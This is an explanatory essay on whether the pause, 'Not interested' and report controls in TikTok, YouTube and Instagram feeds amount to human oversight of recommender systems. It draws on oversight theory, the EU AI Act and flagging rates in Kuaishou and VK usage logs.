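# Pause and report buttons as human oversight of recommender systems

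## How recommender feeds work and what pause and report controls change

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to them. It chooses most of the videos and posts people see in their YouTube, TikTok and Instagram feeds. The companies that run these feeds also provide buttons that let users object by asking for less of something, reporting an item to the company, or pausing all or part of the feed.

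User control is a person's power to change their own feed, while human oversight is people's broader power to understand, correct and stop a system, including what it does to others. A button can give people considerable control over their own feeds but add almost nothing to oversight, depending on where in the making of a feed it takes effect.

### How a feed is made

When someone uploads a video to TikTok, automated systems and moderation teams check it against the company's rules. They remove videos that break the rules and bar those unsuitable for a broad audience from being recommended. According to TikTok's introduction to its recommendation system, the software then retrieves a large number of candidates from the remaining videos. For each candidate, machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip it, follow its author, watch for a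 certain length of time, or mark it "Not interested". The software combines these estimates into one score per video and ranks the videos from highest to lowest. A final check replaces videos that are too similar to those next to them, for instance because they use the same sound. Some fixed rules also apply along the way. For example, the software does not recommend videos from accounts whose owners are under 16.

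Instagram chooses suggested posts in much the same way. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, describes a system that gathers public posts that follow the rules, considers signals about them and ranks them. The listed predictions include how likely the user is to turn on a video's sound, skip the first post in the feed, open a reel in full screen or choose "Interested" if the app asks. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from elsewhere and ranks them all with one model. Documentation of that code on Mintlify, a host for software manuals, lists "not interested", block, mute and report among the predicted responses, along with likes and time spent.

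X's code combines the predictions as a weighted sum, which in general form looks like this:

score = w₁ × P(response 1) + w₂ × P(response 2) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is a weight that the company sets. The weights matter a great deal for anyone who wants to complain. Take an invented case with only three responses, and give finishing a video a weight of 1, liking it 2 and marking it "Not interested" −10. Video A has a 70% chance that the user will finish it, a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of "Not interested", so it scores 0.70 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.60. Video B, at 50%, 8% and 0.2%, scores 0.50 + 0.16 − 0.02 = 0.64 and goes first. Now change the weight on "Not interested" from −10 to −1. A rises to 0.78, B to about 0.66, and A goes first. The user and the videos are the same as before; the company has merely decided to care less about one kind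 of objection. (Twitter's 2023 formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.)

The predictions also draw on other users' behavior. TikTok explains that if another user has engaged with two videos that you engaged with, its system may predict that you will engage with a third that this user liked or watched. Meta's list of signals includes how many times others have scrolled on after viewing a post.

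### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal is an action that a user takes to tell the system something, such as a like, a press of "Not interested" or a report. An implicit signal is behaviour, such as watch time or a skip, that the system treats as a preference although the user did not offer it as one. Researchers disagree about where likes belong. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an audit of TikTok, counts a like as explicit, while *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) groups liking with clicking as implicit. The first usage seems closer to ordinary experience, since someone who likes a post generally means something by it.

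Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of services such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and found a good deal of behaviour that fits neither category. People skipped a post quickly, or clicked on one deliberately, because they expected the system to draw a conclusion from it. The paper calls this "intentional implicit feedback". It opens with the example of a design student who skips quickly past videos of a kind she normally enjoys, hoping Douyin will show her something different. However, a skip looks the same in the data whether the viewer is bored, in a hurry or trying to influence the feed.

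Watch time alone doesn't show whether a viewer wanted to see a clip. Someone who stares at a distressing clip for twenty seconds adds twenty seconds of watch time, and Li and colleagues note that researchers who classify feedback have typically treated such implicit feedback as positive. Explicit signals take more effort from the user but can clearly show what the user doesn't want, so it matters how a company weighs the two. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms. It has provisionally concluded that TikTok puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*.

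On a service that mainly shows people the accounts they chose to follow, they can unfollow an account and be fairly sure of the result. Kaplan and colleagues point out that TikTok instead starts by inferring a new user's interests, chiefly from what she watches, so it is much less clear to her which action would undo an interest it has inferred.

### What each control acts on

The effect of a pause control depends heavily on what it pauses. Break reminders and time limits interrupt the viewer, who then returns to the same feed. For example, TikTok interrupts scrolling at night with a meditation exercise, which Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a New Zealand online-safety guide, lists among the app's controls. Such prompts are also easy to dismiss, which was the European Commission's provisional complaint about TikTok's screen-time tools, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.

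Pausing watch history stops data collection. YouTube lets users pause, edit or delete the record of what they have watched and searched for. Its help page *Manage your recommendations & search results* suggests turning history off while researching a school project on a subject of no personal interest, so that the project does not affect later recommendations. Existing history stays until users delete it, though, and videos they have liked still influence recommendations. To clear video recommendations from the Home page altogether, users have to both turn history off and delete it.

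For 30 days after a user snoozes recommendations on Instagram, the main feed shows no suggested posts from accounts they do not follow. Instagram's "Following" view has a similar effect while the user stays in it, showing posts that Meta has not chosen or ordered for them personally. TikTok's refresh button is weaker. According to the Mozilla Foundation, refreshing deletes no data from TikTok's servers, and the app shows unfamiliar topics for a while but can then drift back to the old ones. Instagram also has a reset, and Palat warns in *Seeing the same Instagram reels on repeat* that users cannot reverse it.

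Negative-feedback controls let users ask for less of something in their own feeds, but what that something is varies by company. YouTube has separate controls for a video ("Not interested") and its source ("Don't recommend channel"). Instagram combines the two in "Not Interested", and Meta says it will stop showing posts from that author and "attempt to demote similar content". In *Testing More Ways to Control What You See on Instagram* (2022), Meta had promised to remove the one post and suggest fewer like it. TikTok's introduction describes its button as limiting "this type of content", while Grover and Wang, two of the company's product heads, describe it as a way to skip future videos from a particular creator or with a particular sound. A user who wants to see less of a topic may therefore see less of a creator instead.

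Topic and keyword tools come closer to what such a user wants. A keyword filter is a rule rather than another input to a prediction, so it removes a matching video however well the video scores. TikTok (2025) reported that people had used its filters on more than 200 million words, and announced a version that uses AI to catch synonyms. TikTok's topic sliders are less strict. The company concedes that they "won't eliminate any topics entirely", according to Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't)*. Instagram's equivalent, "Your Algorithm", lets people add and remove topics. It reached all English-speaking users of Reels, the short-video feed, in January 2026, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram Rolls Out Algorithm Control Option to All English-Speaking Users*. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reported that it reached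 the main feed that June.

Report controls act at a different point, the moderation stage, where the platform decides what may be in the pool at all. When a user reports an item as possibly breaking the platform's rules or the law, the item goes back to moderation.

### Where the controls sit in the apps

Most of these controls are in menus. The table shows how many taps each one takes. A long press counts as one tap, and the count ends when the user has made a choice or opened a report. Most of the steps come from the companies' own pages. The current path for Instagram's snooze comes from Make Tech Easier's *How to Customize Suggested Posts on Instagram*, and the path for reporting a video on Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, comes from Republic World's *YouTube Just Quietly Buried the Dislike Button on Shorts*.

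| App | Control | Steps | Taps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | "Not interested" | More, Not interested | 2 | YouTube |
| YouTube | "Not interested", with a reason | as above, then Tell us why, reason | 4 | YouTube |
| YouTube | "Don't recommend channel" | More, Don't recommend channel | 2 | YouTube |
| YouTube Shorts | Report | three dots, Report | 2 | Republic World |
| TikTok | "Not interested" | long press, Not interested | 2 | TikTok |
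| TikTok | Report | long press, Report | 2 | TikTok |
| Instagram | "Not Interested" | three dots, Not Interested | 2 | Meta |
| Instagram | "Following" view | Following, on the home screen | 1 | Meta |
| Instagram | Snooze suggested posts | three dots, Manage content preferences, switch | 3 | Make Tech Easier |
| Instagram | Reset suggested content | profile, More, Content Preferences, Reset, confirm | at least 5 | Palat |

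Two taps are few, but a user has to know that the menu exists, and nothing on the screen shows that a long press on a video will open it. Kaplan and colleagues found TikTok's "Not interested" option in two places, under the Share menu and behind a long press. They called this arrangement unintuitive and doubt that all users know about it. Share is an odd place to look for a way to get rid of a video. Skipping a video takes one swipe, which the user was going to make anyway.

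The layout of these controls also changes. Instagram once described its snooze as taking two taps, an X on the post and then the snooze option, but it now takes three. Dent's (2026) *YouTube Shorts nixes 'dislikes' and lets you double the playback speed* reports that YouTube removed the dislike button from Shorts in June 2026. YouTube also replaced the thumbs-up with a heart. Showing approval still takes one tap, while showing disapproval now takes two, through the three-dot menu. In Social Media Today's *YouTube updates reaction options for Shorts*, YouTube argues that the menu yields more detailed feedback than a plain thumbs-down, and Republic World adds that viewers can now give a reason, such as that the video was boring or irrelevant. The argument is fair for each individual response, but whether the detail makes up for the extra tap depends on how many people still give feedback.

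Undoing feedback takes even longer. To remove a single post from Instagram's "Not interested" list, users open their profile, a menu, "Your activity" and the list itself, then hold the post and remove it, six taps in all. YouTube's instructions for clearing the same kind of feedback direct users outside YouTube to their Google activity page, where the delete command removes all of it at once.

### One unwanted video

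Suppose a woman scrolling through TikTok comes across a weight-loss video she does not want to see. (EU regulators cited such videos as an example in their case against TikTok, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.) The video has already passed moderation, and the models have predicted that she will respond to it.

She can swipe past the video. Kaplan and colleagues, who ran automated accounts on TikTok, simulated a skip as a view of 0.2 to 2 seconds, roughly as long as a person would take. TikTok lists skipped videos among the things that shape a feed, so her skip should make similar videos somewhat less likely to appear in hers. If she hesitates for ten seconds first, out of curiosity or dismay, the system records that watch time instead of a quick skip. The video remains available to other people. Her swipe may enter the statistics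 used to predict what they will like, as scrolls past a post do on Instagram, but it is one of a great many.

If she holds her finger on the video and taps "Not interested", she gives the system a signal that is harder to misinterpret. TikTok promises to limit content of that type in her feed, but not to remove it entirely, and she cannot tell whether "type" means dieting, this creator or the song in the background. A keyword filter for "weight loss" would be more definite, at least for videos that contain those words. Her tap hardly changes other users' feeds. TikTok predicts who will press "Not interested", and its models presumably learn from earlier presses, so hers may slightly change a prediction for someone else. Tapping the button does not request a review of the video by anyone at the company.

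Of all her options, only reporting the video can directly change what strangers see. TikTok sends a reported video to its moderation team, and if the moderators find that it breaks the rules, they can remove it for everyone or keep it out of recommendations. But many dieting videos that could harm a particular viewer don't break any rules, and reporting those won't help. TikTok also doesn't promise that a report will change her own feed. Its list of predicted responses, which it describes as incomplete, includes "Not interested" but not reports. If she wants to see fewer videos like this and also have this one reviewed, she should use both "Not interested" and the report button.

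The effect of a pause would depend on the app. TikTok's meditation prompt might get her to put the phone down, but the next weight-loss video would still be queued when she picked it up again. If she paused her YouTube watch history before watching such videos, those views would not count towards later recommendations, though her earlier views still would. On Instagram, she could snooze suggested posts and see no weight-loss videos from strangers for 30 days, but she would still see posts from accounts she follows and advertisements, which a different system selects. None of these pauses changes how the platform treats the video, so it would keep reaching other people as before.

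## What human oversight requires, in theory and in the EU AI Act

The woman with the weight-loss video could object to it in several ways. Whether any of them made her an overseer of the system depends on what oversight requires. Most thinking on that question comes from settings with higher stakes than a video feed, such as weapons, courts and child-welfare offices, so applying it to recommender systems takes some care.

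### Where the human stands

Writers on AI policy often classify human oversight by the person's role. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system as it runs and steps in when something goes wrong. A human in command decides whether to use the system and for what purpose, considering its wider effects.

Nobody is in the loop of a recommender feed in this sense, because no person approves each video before it appears on a user's screen. The user is on the loop, but only for her own feed. A moderator who reviews a reported video is in the loop for that video. The company, which chooses the predictions and sets the weights, is in command. The user is in command of her own use of the app, because she can delete it.

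These labels describe a person's position but not whether she can do anything useful from it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) addressed this problem for autonomous weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" of such weapons without a detailed theory of what it meant. They argue that being in the loop is not enough. A person may be able to influence one part of a system but not a more important part. She may lack information or options, as when her whole task is to press a button whenever a light goes on. Or she may misjudge what the system can do.

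They propose two necessary conditions instead. Both come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. This means that the system would have behaved differently, and in the right way, if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. Its answers were correct, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

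Watch time can be a misleading signal of interest, since someone may stare at a clip that distresses her. The "Not interested" button can help the recommender system distinguish distress from interest.

The condition doesn't specify whose reasons the system must track. They may be the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators as well as the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. So if a company's managers want viewing time and the feed reliably delivers it, the feed tracks the managers' reasons. It is then easy to conclude that humans control the feed, but harder to say which humans do.

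The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. In the paper's example of a gap, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. A similar gap could arise in a recommender system if engineers knew how little pressing "Not interested" changes recommendations but regarded what people watch as the users' own choice, while users felt responsible for their feeds but overestimated the button's effect.

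### What makes an overseer effective

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a whole system of people and machines. For judging a particular person with a particular button, a finer instrument comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically someone with authority to influence its operation or effects. Its main purpose, they propose, is to reduce risk. An overseer is then effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

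- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due regard to other people's interests.

The first condition rules out what the paper calls "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the organisation ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts as real. The second condition requires enough knowledge for the job, not perfect knowledge. Under the third, oversight fails if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, however good the controls are. The paper's example is someone who watches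 over a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are better for judging whether oversight is effective than for judging whether something is oversight at all. That limitation matters here because the dispute about user controls is partly about whether to call them oversight.

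In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that people usually meet such conditions. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people do not oversee algorithms as these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged matches by a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

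Green argues that this first flaw leads to a second. If people cannot provide the oversight that the policies require, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to front-line staff. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, agencies would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and wait for public review and approval before adopting it.

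Not all of this applies to feeds. Green's evidence is mostly about people who check a prediction about somebody else, whereas a user who presses "Not interested" is reporting her own reaction. She is unlikely to be wrong about it in the way that a police officer is wrong about a face. But another of his criticisms applies closely to report buttons. Many policies that restrict solely automated decisions let people ask for human review afterwards. Green objects that this puts the burden on individuals who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means and knowledge to use the right, and that a remedy may come slowly. A report button also works after the fact and depends on the person who saw the harmful item.

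### Article 14 and the stop button

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider (roughly, the company that develops the system) can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to implement.

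The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
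- intervene, or interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure"

The last clause adds that the system must come to a halt in a safe state. The meaning is fairly clear for a factory robot. The nearest equivalent for a feed would be a switch that lets someone at the company turn off personalised ranking for everybody and fall back on something simpler, such as posts from followed accounts in date order. A user's pause control does much less, since it affects only her.

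Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. The powers to override and stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the clauses about understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little equivalent, since the law addresses what people do rather than what they want. Sterz and colleagues also criticize the drafting. The stop button is very concrete, while the duty to enable understanding is very vague, and the list omits the system's inputs, which an overseer may also need to understand.

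They also found the mention of automation bias odd, because exhaustion, hindsight bias and many other weaknesses can undermine oversight just as much. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the legal consequences of singling out this bias, including how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it between providers and deployers. The clause requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency, not that they overcome it. Awareness may be hardest to maintain when a system works well. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers of a reliable system have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere, and that after a long period without trouble they may slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A feed that is usually pleasant could plausibly have the same effect on its viewers, who would stop choosing and accept whatever it shows them.

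However, Article 14 concerns the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and nobody has assigned oversight to the viewers of a video feed. An early draft of the Act made this easy to misread because it called the deploying organisation the "user". Parliament proposed "deployer" to prevent confusion with the end user, and the final Act uses that term. Another article requires the deployer's overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. So even if the Act treated a video feed as high-risk, the company could hardly meet the oversight duty just by offering viewers a "Not interested" button.

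### Whether the AI Act reaches recommender systems

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). One amendment would have added recommender systems to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, if they belonged to social media platforms that the EU had designated as very large, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023).

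The amendment would not automatically have made the listed systems high-risk. In another change to the same annex, the European Parliament required them also to meet the criteria in Article 6, which in Parliament's version depended on whether they posed a significant risk of harm. A platform could therefore have argued that its feed was not high-risk. Parliament's text would also have made "human agency and oversight" a general principle for every AI system, according to the European Parliament's summary, but operators would only have had to "make every effort" to follow it.

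The entry for recommender systems was dropped during negotiations with the member states. The position that the European Parliament (2024) adopted on 13 March 2024 replaced the amendments of the previous June, and the final Annex III has no such entry. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover the annex's eight areas, which range from biometrics and employment to law enforcement and democratic processes. The draft describes the list of uses as exhaustive. The Commission can change the list only through a further legal act, under conditions set by the AI Act.

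Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, so software that ranks job applicants for an employer can be high-risk, but the list does not include ranking videos for viewers. The entry closest to social media covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum. A general entertainment feed would probably fall outside it even if the feed swayed voters, because that is not its declared purpose. The European Commission explains that a company cannot change a system's class by adding human involvement. Human oversight is a duty that applies once a system is classed as high-risk.

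*Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, gives a second way for AI to be high-risk. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws. This applies to machines and similar goods, and doesn't seem to cover a feed on a phone.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 14 will not cover recommender feeds even after those dates, and the EU rules for them come mainly from the DSA. Article 14 is still a useful standard for comparison because it shows what EU lawmakers thought oversight should include when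 they took a risk seriously.

### Testing the three controls

The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues give different results for different risks. In the weight-loss video example, one risk is that such videos harm the woman watching, and the other is that they harm other people to whom the system recommends them. The table shows how well a typical pause, a press of "Not interested" and a report meet the conditions for each risk.

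| Condition | Pause | "Not interested" | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Full over her own viewing while it lasts; none over other people's feeds | Some over her own feed, by an amount that the company sets; almost none over others' | None that is certain over her own feed; can lead to removal for everyone, but moderators decide |
| Epistemic access | Good on what stops; poor on whether the feed will be different afterwards | Good on her own reaction; poor on what the system will treat as similar | Good on the item; poor on how moderators will read the rules and how many people the item reaches |
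| Self-control | Weak if a prompt interrupts her and one tap dismisses it; better if she sets the pause in advance | Fair, if she knows where the button is and stops scrolling to use it | Fair, for the same reasons |
| Fitting intentions | Fit for protecting herself; not directed at others | Usually a matter of taste; may include concern for her own wellbeing | Often fit, since she is alerting someone to a possible breach; can be spiteful |

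"Not interested" is the hardest control to judge on causal power. If the company gives predicted objections a low weight, the button still feeds into the score but may not change which video comes first. By the paper's standard, the button is a pseudo-option if pressing it cannot make a relevant difference. Users cannot tell this from the button itself, so finding out requires tests of live feeds.

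Having no real choice may also affect how people see their own part in an outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Because a drone crash is very different from a video feed, this is at most a hint that people who suspect a button does nothing will feel less responsible for what they are shown.

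Pause controls do well on causal power but worst on self-control, which is a problem because many people want them to make up for a lack of self-control. Sterz and colleagues list severe lack of sleep among the things that can deprive an overseer of self-control. TikTok's meditation prompt appears at night, when a viewer may be short of sleep, and leaves the decision to her. A limit she set earlier in the day would rely on her when she was more rested, but it also fails if she can dismiss it at night.

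Reporting leaves the decision to a moderator, but that doesn't necessarily disqualify it as oversight. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk, so a user can notice a video and a moderator can use their power to remove it. The effective overseer, if there is one, is then the pair, and the arrangement works only if the moderator has the time and knowledge to judge the video properly. Neither the user nor the moderator has any say over why the system recommended it.

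Fitting intentions are harder to ensure than they seem. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager whose duty to hire the best candidates gets in the way of guarding against unfairness in the hiring software. A viewer has a milder version of this conflict, because she opened the app to enjoy herself and protecting strangers takes time away from that. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which extends the four conditions with ideas from work psychology, suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, partly because overseers then see their contribution as meaningful. A viewer therefore has little reason to keep pressing the buttons if the app never shows her what her presses have changed.

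### The argument that user control is not oversight

Critics of these controls can put their case as an argument with four premises.

1. To oversee a system, people must be able to understand, correct and stop it, including what it does to others.
2. A user's controls change one feed, or send one item for review.
3. The user cannot see what the system is aiming at, or what it could have shown her instead.
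4. Nobody has to answer for what happens after she presses a button, or if she never presses one.

The conclusion is that a user who has these controls does not thereby oversee the recommender system.

Premise 1 is partly a choice of definition, and a defender of the buttons can reject it. The working definition in Sterz and colleagues requires only that some person supervises a system, usually with authority to influence it, and a user supervises the stream of videos on her own phone. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as "the system". She has some oversight if it is her feed, but almost none if it is the models, weights and pool of videos that produce everyone's feeds. The wider reading seems better, because the company makes the decisions that cause the most concern, such as how much an objection counts, once for everybody.

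Premise 2 is true of pauses and almost true of "Not interested". Reports are a partial exception, since one report can lead to the removal of a video for millions of people. But the report corrects only one output, and a system that favours extreme dieting videos because they hold attention will recommend others.

The third premise needs qualifying. A determined user can learn roughly what a feed is optimized for from what the companies publish, but she never sees the videos ranked just below the one on her screen, so she cannot tell whether a slightly different weighting would have served her better. The tracking test is also hard for her to apply, because it concerns what the feed would have done if her reasons had been different, and she only sees what it did. She can press "Not interested" and wait, but feeds change from day to day anyway, and she has no second feed without the press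 for comparison. Feeds therefore do poorly by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard that designers should not make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do.

Premise 4 supports the conclusion only if oversight requires somebody to be answerable, which premise 1 doesn't say. The tracing condition can supply that requirement, and anyone who rejects tracing can drop premise 4 and still reach the conclusion from the other three. Premise 4 also slightly overstates the facts, because the DSA obliges platforms to respond to some reports. A user who presses "Not interested" gets no comparable response. The company may act on her request fully, partly or not at all, and she receives no decision she could challenge.

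### Two replies, and what would decide

One reply is that people are the best judges of their own feeds. A dieting video that is harmless to most viewers may be dangerous to someone recovering from an eating disorder, and no moderator or engineer knows that she is watching, but she does. For risks that depend so heavily on the person, she has better epistemic access than anyone at the company, and Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the purpose. This seems right for such risks, but it is less convincing for harms that build up slowly, since a person may not notice that six months of such videos have changed how she eats. The reply also doesn't cover effects on other people. If it succeeds, it shows that user controls can be oversight of one feed, which is consistent with premise 1.

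The other, more ambitious reply is that presses from many users might together steer the whole system. One press does almost nothing to other people's feeds, but companies can train their models on presses from millions of users. Those users would then oversee the system collectively. The tracking condition allows for this, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no limit on how many models and devices can stand between human reasons and their effects. If enough people object to a kind of video and the system then shows less of it to everybody, the system is responding to human reasons.

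A crowd of people who each dislike a video fails the tracing condition, because no one in it understands what the system will do with their dislike or expects to answer for it. Sterz and colleagues leave group responsibility out of their definition for simplicity and think one could add it, but a group that has never deliberated and doesn't know it exists would be a strange candidate for such responsibility. The crowd also has no say over how much weight its objections get. Tracing would be satisfied if someone at the company read the pooled complaints, understood them and had to act on them, but the overseer would then be that employee, with the clicks as her evidence.

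Parts of this dispute can be tested. To find out whether users can correct their own feeds, researchers can run matched pairs of sock-puppet accounts, which are controlled by software. One account presses "Not interested" on a topic and the other does not. Any lasting difference between their feeds beyond ordinary variation is the effect of the button. This measures only whether the button changes the feed, and testing whether people use it well requires human subjects. A platform could give some people working buttons and others placebo buttons, then ask both groups weeks later how many of the videos they were glad to have watched. If the two groups gave the same answers, satisfaction with a control would be poor evidence that it works.

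Testing the claim about pooled clicks requires a different experiment, which only a platform could run. The platform would train two versions of its ranking model, one with everybody's "Not interested" presses and one without, and serve them to two random groups of people who never press the button. If the two groups saw much the same videos, the presses would help at most the people who made them. If the group served by the first model saw clearly fewer of the videos that others had objected to, users' combined presses would have some influence on the system. Showing that a person was also overseeing the system would require internal company records of who read the complaints, what they changed as a result, and whether anyone could have required them to explain a decision to change nothing.

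## How often people use the controls, in usage logs and surveys

Users can collectively influence a recommender system through these buttons only if they press them, and logs from two video services suggest that they rarely do. The usual measure is the intervention rate, the number of times a user presses a control divided by the number of items shown to that user. Someone who objects to two videos out of 1,000 has an intervention rate of 0.2%. Logs record this without relying on anyone's memory, but they don't show why the user didn't object to the other 998 videos. To learn the reasons, researchers have to ask people, who may misremember what they did.

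### A month of flags on Kuaishou

Kuaishou is a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public log of about 27,000 Kuaishou users, covering 8 April to 8 May 2022. About 29% of the users in the log gave negative feedback on at least one video during that month.

The paper calls a video "reported" if a user pressed either "Do not recommend" or "Report". Its figures combine the two buttons, so they don't show how many people pressed "Report". "Flag" is a clearer word for pressing either button.

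After some filtering, 7,601 users who had flagged something remained. The median user saw 4,623 videos, and heavy viewers raised the mean to 7,417. Of these users, 60.1% flagged fewer than 1 in every 1,000 videos they saw, 25.1% flagged between 1 and 3 in 1,000, and 10.9% flagged between 3 and 10 in 1,000. The remaining 296 people (3.9%) flagged 10 or more in 1,000, and they made up about 1% of everyone in the log.

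These rates partly reflect how much people watch. Everyone in the group flagged at least one video, so a user could fall below 1 in 1,000 only by seeing more than 1,000 videos. A person who flagged one of 400 videos has a rate of 0.25%, while a person who flagged seven of 8,000 has a lower rate, about 0.09%. Because the data cover a single month, someone who flags a video every few months would probably count as a person who never does.

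In the log, about 2.6% of the videos these users watched were repeats, and about 8% of users saw a video again after flagging it. Most of those users flagged such a video a second time. The log does not show how often the videos would have returned without a flag, so the 8% does not measure how well the buttons work. It does show that flagging a video did not reliably block even that same video.

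A slightly larger group, nearly 9% of users, didn't flag a video the first time they saw it but did the second time. On average, they spent half a second on it the first time and nearly eleven seconds the second. De Toni and colleagues suggest that these users had skipped the video at first or had found flagging too cumbersome, since both buttons took several taps. In either case, a missing flag is weak evidence that a viewer didn't mind a video.

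These usage logs record behaviour better than any survey, because they don't depend on who chose to answer. But they cover one app in one country in spring 2022, and both the app and its users' habits may have changed since.

### Dislikes on VK

A more recent and much larger log comes from VK, a Russian social network. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of data from its short-video service, in which 10 million users were shown videos about 40.8 billion times. Those users pressed dislike 11.9 million times, or about once in every 3,400 showings. The average user saw about 4,100 videos and disliked 1.2 of them.

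Other reactions were far more common. Users liked a video about once in 35 showings, or roughly 99 times for every dislike. They opened the comments once in 85 showings and shared a video once in 155. Even bookmarking, at about once in 1,000, was more than three times as frequent as disliking. Some of this gap is expected because the system selects videos that people will probably enjoy. Poslavsky and colleagues report that most users produced few views and likes, while a small group produced most of the activity. If dislikes follow the same pattern, most people on VK pressed the dislike button rarely or never.

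The difference between VK's 1 in 3,400 and Kuaishou's 1 in 1,000 doesn't show that Russians complain less, because VK's figure includes users who never objected and the Kuaishou rates exclude them. A dislike is also a vaguer request than "Do not recommend". The VK log keeps only the details of a user's first encounter with each video, so it would miss objections made on a second encounter, which nearly 9% of the Kuaishou group made. The log also has no field for reports.

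### What it would take to flag everything

In the Kuaishou data, users averaged 7,417 videos over 31 days, so thorough flagging would mean considering about 239 videos a day. Of the people who flagged anything, 60% flagged at most 0.1% of their videos. At a rate of 0.1%, a user with the average number of videos would make about 7 flags a month.

The log doesn't record how many videos were unwanted, so nobody knows how many that user should have flagged. If 5% were unwanted, that would be 371 videos a month, and the user's 7 flags would cover about 2% of them. Assuming it takes 5 seconds to open the menu, choose an option and return to the feed, flagging all 371 would take about 31 minutes a month, or one minute a day. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed share of unwanted videos.

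| Share of videos unwanted | Unwanted videos a month | Share of them covered by 7 flags | Time to flag them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74 | about 10% | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 371 | about 2% | 31 minutes |
| 20% | 1,483 | about 0.5% | 2 hours 4 minutes |

For the median viewer, who saw 4,623 videos, the middle assumption gives 231 unwanted videos and about 19 minutes of flagging.

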